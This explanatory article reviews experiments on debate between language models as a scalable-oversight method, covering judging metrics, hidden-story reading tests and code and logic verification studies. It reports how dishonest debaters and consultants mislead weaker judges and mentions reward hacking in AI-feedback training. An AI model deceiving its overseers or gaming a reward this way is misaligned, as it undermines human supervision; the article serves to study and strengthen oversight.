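# Do debates between language models reward good arguments? The evidence and the ways debate fails

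## What an LLM debate is, and what tracking argument quality would mean

In an LLM debate, two or more large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, argue over a question. In some debates a judge, either a person or another model, reads the arguments and decides who is right. In others there is no judge, and the models keep talking until they vote or agree.

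AI safety researchers are interested in such debates as a way to approach scalable oversight, the problem of how people, or weaker models that people trust, can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that common training methods depend on a rater's ability to recognise a correct or useful output. A rater who cannot tell a sound proof from a plausible wrong one will reward both, so the model learns to produce plausible proofs whether or not they are sound. In a debate, a second system of equal ability earns its reward by pointing out what is wrong, so the rater only has to recognise a flaw once it has been shown, not find it. This helps only if good arguments tend to beat bad ones in front of that rater, which has to be tested by experiment.

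### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to play a debate game. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters learn by self-play, as the Go program AlphaZero did. Copies of one model play each other many times, and an algorithm reinforces the behavior that wins. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

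They illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change after every statement, but the judge never has to consider everything about Alaska and Bali. The debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments, and each debater has a strong incentive to choose the branch that hurts the opponent most. A debater who switches to Hawaii partway through should lose, because the objection to the old answer still stands. Irving and colleagues argue, by analogy with complexity theory, that debate could allow a judge of modest ability to settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

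The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another. Where it holds, the hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone.

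They also saw that the premise might fail because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias. A debater could open with a falsehood the judge already believes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questioned whether the premise holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

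Later experiments depart from the proposal in ways that affect how to read them. In the original game, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, whatever either model believes. Irving and colleagues also did this in a small trial with images, reasoning that if the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy. They also wanted the judge to vote automatically against any debater caught lying, a rule that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) drops. Many experiments also skip training and prompt existing models to debate before a judge. As Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the theory applies only to debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts,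 so results from prompting are a proxy for how trained debaters would perform.

### Two procedures under one name

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes judge-mediated debate from multi-agent debate. In judge-mediated debate, the participants address a judge, who alone decides which answer is correct. In multi-agent debate, several models read each other's answers and revise their own over some number of rounds, then settle on an answer by vote or consensus. Researchers use multi-agent debate mainly to get more accurate answers, and no model in the group has an incentive to expose errors. A judge can be persuaded by a clever falsehood, while a group without a judge can abandon a correct answer because most of its models started with a wrong one.

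Judge-mediated debates need not be symmetrical. Sometimes two debaters defend rival answers. Sometimes a proposer gives an answer and a critic assesses it, and then a good deal depends on what the critic stands to gain. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, pay the critic whatever share of the reward the proposer fails to get, so the critic profits only from rejection, even when the answer is right. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

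### What a debate has to beat

A judge's score after a debate means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for one answer and the judge may question it. In the standard version, the experimenters run every question twice, with the consultant defending the correct answer once and the wrong answer once, so a judge who believes every consultant gets exactly half the verdicts right. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue more bluntly that beating it amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

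In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. This removes the handicap, but current models mostly choose correctly, so a gullible judge scores well. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. With a weak judge and a strong model, OpenTrust would be more accurate than real supervision, although it involves no supervision. The informative cases in open consultancy are therefore those in which the model chooses the wrong answer.

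The other comparison is direct answering, in which the judge answers the question alone, with no arguments from other models. A debate that leaves the judge no more accurate than this has added nothing, and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues treats a clear win over direct answering as the strong evidence that debate still lacked. What such a win proves depends on what the judge could see. In a hidden-passage debate, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, so the judge may improve simply because the debaters quoted the right lines. Experimenters can also measure the judge's accuracy with the whole text, which serves as a ceiling. When the judge and the debaters all see the same problem, a gain is better evidence that the arguments helped the judge check an answer. Direct answering also records what the judge believed before the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through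 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) stresses that without this record, accuracy after a debate may reflect only what the judge already knew.

### Truth, support and persuasion

A judge may pick a winner because the conclusion is true, because the argument supports it well, or because the speech is persuasive. These qualities often occur together, but a speech can have any one of them without the others.

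A debater might argue that Canberra is the capital of Australia because capital cities are always inland. The conclusion is true, but the argument is bad, and a judge who thinks of a coastal capital such as Lisbon will see that.

Another debater argues that a shop was open last Monday because its posted hours include Mondays and its till had recorded sales every Monday for the previous three years. The debater presents this evidence as a jumble of dates, and the judge can't follow it. The argument is still a good one. Its conclusion is false, though, because the owner fell ill that morning and stayed at home.

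A third debater confidently says that everybody knows astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. The judge accepts the claim, although it is false and the debater offers no support for it.

Research on computational argumentation, the branch of computer science that analyses arguments in text, has a finer vocabulary for this. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories from Aristotle onward and sorted the qualities of an argument under three heads, a division that *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses:

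- **Logical quality**, or cogency: the premises are worth believing, they bear on the conclusion, and together they are enough to draw it.
- **Dialectical quality**, or reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve the disagreement in a way the audience can accept, which includes an adequate rebuttal of the objections one could foresee.
- **Rhetorical quality**, or effectiveness: the argument persuades its audience, with the help of credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting style and a sensible order.

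The argument about the shop has logical quality. If the opponent then produces a neighbour who saw the shutters down on Monday, and the debater only repeats the till records, the premises are as true as before, but the argument fails dialectically because it doesn't answer the new evidence. Rhetorical quality is close to persuasiveness, so a test of whether debate rewards good arguments has to concern logical and dialectical quality. Clarity doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it helps a judge follow a sound argument but also makes a bad one easier to accept.

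People can only partly tell these qualities apart, on the evidence that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected. Three annotators rated 320 short texts from debate websites, 304 of which all three considered to be arguments. Their scores for cogency and effectiveness rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. This doesn't establish that cogent arguments persuade more, though they may, because the same three people gave both scores and nobody measured whether any reader changed their mind. The annotators agreed moderately at best. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the best-matched pair reached only 0.51 for overall quality and 0.26 for emotional appeal. Only one of the 304 arguments got the top mark from a majority of annotators for answering foreseeable objections, so unanswered objections were common in human arguments well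 before language models were used to debate.

Debate can work as supervision only if true answers allow better arguments than false ones, and the judge responds to the better argument rather than its delivery. Judge accuracy shows only whether both conditions held together. A judge tracks argument quality if the verdicts change when the support gets stronger or weaker, but not when only the wording changes. Testing this requires changing the support while keeping the truth of the conclusion fixed, or changing the rhetoric while keeping the support fixed.

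### How experimenters keep score

Most of the standard metrics measure only verdicts, not the arguments behind them. For that reason, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, call the choice of a winner a coarse measurement. Even in the mathematics debates studied by Kenton and colleagues (2026), where the judge reads whole solutions, only the final answer counts, and a solution can reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

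Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer:

accuracy = correct verdicts / all verdicts

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer, right or wrong. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, have the two debaters swap sides and take the average:

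win rate with sides swapped = ½ × (win rate on the original sides + win rate on the opposite sides)

A debater that scores above one half is more persuasive than its opponent. Researchers can compute this score without knowing the correct answers, which makes it attractive when those answers can't be determined.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the win rates of many debaters on one scale. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

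expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Debaters with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50 per cent, and a 100-point lead raises it to 64 per cent. Khan and colleagues also rate each model separately for defending correct and incorrect answers. The gap between the two ratings measures the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion from correctness in the training objective. In one condition a debating strategy gains rating by winning, and in the other a pair of strategies gains rating when the judge ends up with the correct answer.

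A debater can win often without the judge reliably identifying the truth. Suppose a debater meets one weaker opponent in 100 debates and defends the truth in 50 of them. It wins 40 of those 50 (80 per cent) and 30 of the 50 in which it defends the falsehood (60 per cent). Its overall win rate is 70 per cent, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 147 points. But the judge was right only in the 40 debates that the debater won with the truth and the 20 that it lost with the falsehood, so the judge's accuracy is 60 per cent, ten points above chance.

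Now put a less persuasive debater in its place, one that wins 35 of its 50 debates with the truth and only 5 of its 50 with the falsehood. Its win rate is 40 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time. When a debater defends each side equally often, only the difference between its two win rates matters:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (win rate with the truth − win rate with the falsehood)

Khan and colleagues measure judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, where neither side has more skill than the other.

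Whether 80 against 60 is a success depends on how the verdicts will be used. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the same two figures in an example, as the probabilities that a judge believes a truthful model and a lying one. They propose scoring a protocol by the difference of the logarithms, log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. A positive score means that a model free to choose its side would do better arguing for the truth, which is what matters most if the verdicts serve as a training reward. But a positive score doesn't make the verdicts themselves reliable, since four in ten were wrong in the 100 debates above.

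When a judge has to approve or reject a single proposed answer, there are two ways to go wrong, and the measures start from four counts. True positives (TP) are correct answers that the judge approves, and false negatives (FN) are correct answers that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are wrong answers that it approves. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that get through:

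false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Elasky and colleagues consider false approvals more harmful in training than false rejections. A false approval teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

The F1 score for a class of answers is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For correct answers, precision is the share of approved answers that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that win approval. The same calculation works for wrong answers and rejections, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores:

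F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = ½ × (F1 for correct answers + F1 for wrong answers)

Both classes weigh the same, however rare one of them is. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts at once. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

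Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that accuracy and the ordinary F1 score can look far too good when one class is much larger than the other. The MCC is high only if the results are good in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Kenton and colleagues chose the MCC for their 2026 training study partly for this reason. They treat a fall in the MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without doing the task better.

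In a second invented example, 90 of 100 proposed answers are correct and 10 are wrong. A lenient judge approves 98 of them. A careful judge makes the same number of mistakes, but with a different mix of approving wrong answers and rejecting correct ones.

| | Lenient judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (TP) | 89 | 82 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong answers approved (FP) | 9 | 2 |
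| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 1 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 90% | 20% |
| F1 for correct answers | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| MCC | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, and the lenient one has a slightly higher ordinary F1 score for correct answers. Yet the lenient judge accepts nine of the ten wrong answers. Its accuracy is 90 per cent because the proposer was usually right. If half the answers were wrong, and the judge's acceptance rates for right answers and for wrong answers each stayed the same, its accuracy would drop to about 54 per cent, while its false positive rate would still be 90 per cent.

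## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The best-known evidence that debate helps a judge comes from reading-comprehension experiments. They use QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Experimenters keep two answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. A person or model that has read the story plays the expert. The judge, who has read little or none of it, stands in for a supervisor who knows less than the system they supervise.

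### Arguments that did not help

The first attempts failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three snippets copied from the story. Each time a judge picked their answer, the writers earned ten cents if it was correct and fifty cents if it was wrong. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question and rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' snippets, and the story with snippets and arguments.

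The snippets made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that fooled hurried readers and that careful readers also rated the best decoy. On these questions, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with snippets, and 71.7 per cent with snippets and arguments.

The two sides had written independently, so neither had answered the other, and rebuttals might have helped the judges. To test this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to rebut the existing arguments. They kept the 16 best judges from a pool of 32 and allowed them up to five minutes per judgment, again with the story at hand. Judges who saw only snippets were right 74.8 per cent of the time. Those who also saw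 arguments were right 72.8 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent after reading the rebuttals. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Two people who rated a sample of the arguments for quality gave higher marks to those for the correct answers, so there was probably a detectable difference in quality that didn't help the judges.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University took the story away from the judge. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from the university's debate team. Both debaters write an opening statement at the same time and then take turns. A speech has at most 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation, and the software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can trust the wording. After each round the judge gives a probability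 for each answer, puts questions to the debaters, and decides whether to continue. The judge's score is

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once on 50:50 scores −1. Continuing twice and ending at 90 per cent on the correct answer scores about −0.25, but 90 per cent on the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe, and by stopping when another round would teach them little.

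One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A had the correct answer, that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Debater B had to argue that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge began at 50:50 between the two answers.

1. A quoted a report that two Cuban agents were under arrest over a cache of weapons, and that they blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. B quoted what Pashkov told the Cubans at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge missed A's mention of weapons, moved to 70 per cent for B, and asked A to show that the Russian was Pashkov.
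2. A quoted Pashkov describing himself as "short and fat" when someone asked his hospital-gown size, and objected that B had proved only that a sale took place. B quoted more friendly talk from the sale. The judge admitted the oversight, moved to 60 per cent for A, and asked how exactly Pashkov had framed the Cubans.
3. A replied that B's conversation came before the frame-up, and quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he had lifted from the Cubans in a stolen car. B quoted a longer stretch of the sale, which happened to include Pashkov pocketing that invoice.
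4. The judge ended the debate at 99 per cent for A, because A's evidence came later in the story and B had not contested it.

Another judge considered the same question with a single consultant, who defended the wrong answer for eleven speeches. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned the arrests but left out the planted invoice and the Cubans' complaint. The judge suspected that something was missing but still chose the wrong answer, with 60 per cent confidence. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, but judges also did better in debates overall. They were right in 84 per cent of 154 human debates and 74 per cent of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies scored worse on average than if they had stopped at once at 50:50.

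The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The consultancies began months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people. The difference was barely significant after adjusting for who was judging.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies. When GPT-4 defended a wrong answer as a consultant, it misled the judge 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for human consultants. GPT-4 also provided less evidence in debates. The two GPT-4 debaters together quoted 127 characters of new text per round, out of 500 allowed, while human debaters quoted 362.

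### Selecting for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues got the positive result with models, which Michael and colleagues had failed to do. Two copies of a model debate for three rounds, in speeches of at most 150 words. They are prompted to open with the context a judge needs, attack the opponent's case in the second round, and answer the opponent's criticism in the third. They put quotations between tags, and a program searches the story for the exact words, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and marks each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. With the first prompts, the model judge believed unverified ones just as readily, so getting it to follow this instruction took some work.

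Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection to make the debaters more persuasive without training them. The debater writes up to 32 versions of a speech. Another model, which can't read the story either, sees each version next to a dummy reply in which the opponent only insists that it is right. This model estimates how likely it would be to pick the debater's answer, and the version with the highest estimate goes into the debate, whether or not that answer is correct.

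For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of every speech. The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judge accuracy | Khan and colleagues, model judge | Khan and colleagues, human judges | Michael and colleagues, human experts | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 48% | 60% | not measured | not measured |
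| Consultancy | 54% | 78% | 74% | 80% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| With the whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% | about 92.5% (estimate) | about 92.5% (estimate) |

The 60 per cent for people who answered without a debate comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the gain of 28 points is approximate. For the model judge, one can ask how much of the handicap debate removed:

share of the gap recovered = (debate − direct answering) / (whole story − direct answering)

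This gives (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 60 per cent. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy, whichever model judged.

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models, with different amounts of selection and revision, and ran a tournament on 291 questions to give each an Elo rating. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on other questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, which is the result that drew the most attention. More persuasive debaters were better at defending either answer, but they improved more with the correct one. Consultants, by contrast, improved more with the wrong answer as selection made them more persuasive, and judge accuracy fell.

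### Why the results diverged

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why debate helped their judges but not those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates could always run for another round, so a debater could never count on a false claim going unanswered. Their judges could also ask questions. They saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, whereas the earlier judges could skim the story and pay little attention to the arguments.

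Later results count against the first two reasons. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who read a finished transcript, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained debaters on QuALITY, also found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two, even though debaters can't rebut each other in a one-turn debate. The most likely explanation is therefore that the judges couldn't read the story. This isn't proven, because the writers, the judges and the choice of questions differed too, and none of these experiments gave some judges the story and withheld it from others in otherwise identical debates.

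The disagreement over GPT-4 has a more ordinary explanation. Khan and colleagues used a newer version, selected its best speeches, and worked hard on prompts that stopped it from conceding when it was defending the wrong answer. Their debaters also relied mainly on verified quotations. Michael and colleagues suspected that they hadn't worked hard enough on their own GPT-4 prompt.

### Evidence or argument

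Khan and colleagues infer that optimising models to persuade can make them more truthful. Their data show that it made verdicts more accurate in this game, but the gain may come from retrieval. Two expert debaters with opposite aims each search thousands of words for the lines that help them most, and between them they may give the judge the few passages that settle the question. If so, the judge might do as well with those passages alone, without hearing any arguments.

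Khan and colleagues ran almost exactly that test. They let the experts supply quotations only, arguments only, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. Arguments alone gave the lowest accuracy, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Quotations alone gave the highest, well above quotations with arguments, so adding arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because they make debates easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. The 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, which gave human judges snippets and arguments, followed the same pattern, though adding arguments made little difference either way.

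Other findings also suggest that quotations mattered. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey from Khan and colleagues, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on the quotations. The stronger versions of each model used more verified quotations, so a higher Elo rating partly reflects more evidence. Khan and colleagues also read the debates that human judges had got wrong. In 67 per cent of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, while only 2 per cent involved a bad leap of logic by the judge.

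Debate's advantage can't come simply from showing the judge more of the story. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8 per cent of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5 per cent, yet the judges of the debates were more accurate. A lying consultant can quote at length and still leave out the line that matters. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that went wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has every reason to produce that evidence, as Debater A did with the planted invoice. So the contest between debaters does help the judge, but much of that help comes from the choice of what the judge gets to see.

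Judges surely weigh arguments to some extent as well. In the *Cool War* debate, the judge had to see that a spy's friendly words to his customers needn't reveal his motive, and that a later betrayal is better evidence of it. A's argument made this easier to notice. We don't know whether the judge would have noticed it from the same quotations without A's commentary, and we can't work that out from overall accuracy.

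There are further reasons to be cautious about the link between persuasion and truth. Picking the best of at most 32 speeches is weak optimization compared with training, and it may never find the most effective dishonest strategies. The models' earlier training also favoured honesty, and they tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. Ratings from model judges also don't transfer neatly to people. When Khan and colleagues showed human judges two weaker debaters, accuracy fell, as expected, but the two debaters gave very similar results even though their ratings differed by 139 Elo points. People and models seem to find different things persuasive. Model judges also favoured longer speeches and answers in certain positions, so Khan and colleagues capped speech length and had the model judge each debate with the answers in both orders.

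If the gain comes mostly from access to hidden text, it should shrink when the judge can see the text. The 2022 experiments suggest that it does, though their judges had limited time to read. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly when given the whole story and no debate, far above the 76 per cent it scored when judging a debate. On tasks without hidden text, Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4 judge with GPT-4 debaters generally did worse than GPT-4 answering alone. They suggest that such a judge can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, which would explain why it did no better with a debate, but not why it did worse.

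### When the judge can check a little

Real supervisors will often be able to check a few claims but not all. A small 2026 experiment tested this situation with texts that no judge could have seen before. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents. It also wrote 106 questions that required combining several facts. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters.

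The judge couldn't read the description, and the debaters had no tool for verified quotations. The judge could send a fixed number of factual claims from the debate to an "oracle". This was another copy of the large model, and it had the text. The oracle could reply that the text supported the claim, contradicted it, or didn't address it. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

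| Claims the judge could check | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Small judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39. Letting the large judge check two claims raised its number of wrong verdicts from about 6 to about 30. Twenty checks may have removed the problem, but a true error rate of several per cent could easily have produced no errors in 39 debates.

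In the left-hand column, the large judge was correct 98 per cent of the time without any verification. This is surprising because Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Lies may be hard to sustain against a good opponent, or the correct answers may have sounded better, since the same model had written both answers to each question. The experiment had no reported direct-answering baseline, so we can't separate these two explanations.

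The experimenter then read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60 per cent of the large judge's cases, the judge had checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle had rejected it. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the oracle should have replied that the text didn't address the claim. Instead it answered no. A more careful oracle might prevent many of these errors.

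It would help the small judge less. In about 80 per cent of that judge's cases, the dishonest debater had said something true but irrelevant, the oracle correctly confirmed it, and the judge took the confirmation as a reason to believe the whole argument. Debaters can misuse verified quotations in the same way. For example, Pashkov's remark about the United States appears word for word in *The Cool War*, but it was the best evidence for the wrong answer.

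## Code and logic problems that the judge can see

When the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer, debaters have no hidden text to reveal, so a debate can help only by making the answer easier to check.

### Nine tasks in 2024

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged.

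Debate beat consultancy throughout, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it hardly beat having the judge answer directly. On the text-only questions without an article, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately after a debate (p = 0.037), while debate made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models' training had prepared them to answer questions but not to judge debates.

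Kenton and colleagues also tested models that choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it chose and the other has to oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, judges accepted slightly fewer of the correct choices but rejected many more of the wrong ones. The drawback is that the first debater chose correctly on 84 per cent of the text-only questions without an article, so its opponent usually had to defend a wrong answer. They suggested letting both debaters choose freely, even if they chose the same answer.

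### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues built their 2026 experiments on that idea. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic works through it and says whether it agrees and why. They then write two rounds of speeches, and neither may change position. Both write at the same time, so neither sees the other's speech from the current round. The judge, who has seen the problem and the solution from the start, then decides whether the solution is correct.

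To find out which part of this helps, Elasky and colleagues compared four formats, which differ in what the judge reads:

- the solution alone;
- the solution and the proposer's further defence of it, which is open consultancy;
- the solution and the critic's opening statement;
- the full debate.

The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce the exact result for a new grid. The proposer and critic were always a stronger model from the same developer as the judge, sometimes by a large margin. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent.

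The table gives macro-F1 scores from a June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The last column also gives macro-F1, scoring the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as if it were a verdict, using the counts in the original paper.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution alone | With defence | With critic's opening | Full debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
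| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.74 |

In the top three rows, debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points. It also beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points, so debate didn't win only because an unopposed defence had misled the judge. The bottom two rows show no detectable gain, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to three to five points. More text doesn't explain the successes either. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen judge a second independent consultant, its score rose by only two points, which could easily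 be chance.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from rejecting more wrong solutions. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. The usual false positive rate, which is the share of wrong solutions approved, fell further, from roughly 61 to 33 per cent for the Qwen judge, 49 to 22 for Gemini and 70 to 47 for Opus. False rejections hardly changed. Even with a useful critic, these judges still approved between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions.

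The Opus judge, by contrast, was too strict when it read the solution alone, and 21 per cent of its verdicts were rejections of correct grids. The proposer's explanation cut these to 2.5 per cent but raised false approvals from 16 to 28 per cent of verdicts. Adding the critic brought false approvals back down to 18.5 per cent. Debate worked better than the bare solution for this judge because it led the judge to accept correct answers that it would otherwise have rejected.

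### What the critic has to offer

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them.

The first condition concerns the difference between two scores:

critic–judge gap = critic's macro-F1 − judge's macro-F1 on the solution alone

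In the table, the gap is 12 to 19 points in the three pairings where debate helped, about one point for the smaller Qwen pairing and about minus six for gpt-oss. All the debater models, including those in the pairings where debate failed, were better at checking solutions than at finding them. They solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems but judged 76 to 91 per cent of the solutions correctly. This difference doesn't explain why debate helped in some pairings and not others, because a critic who is good at checking adds little if the judge is equally good at it.

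To measure the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking itself, such as tracing the program on some input. Where debate helped, judges had checked in 78 to 100 per cent of their correct verdicts, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after a consultancy but only 31 per cent after a debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67 and 53 per cent. When these two judges read only the critic's opening, the figures fell to 16 and 25 per cent respectively. Apparently they checked less when another model seemed to have done the checking already. No person verified the labels, but a consistent labelling bias would not easily produce a drop as large as gpt-oss's.

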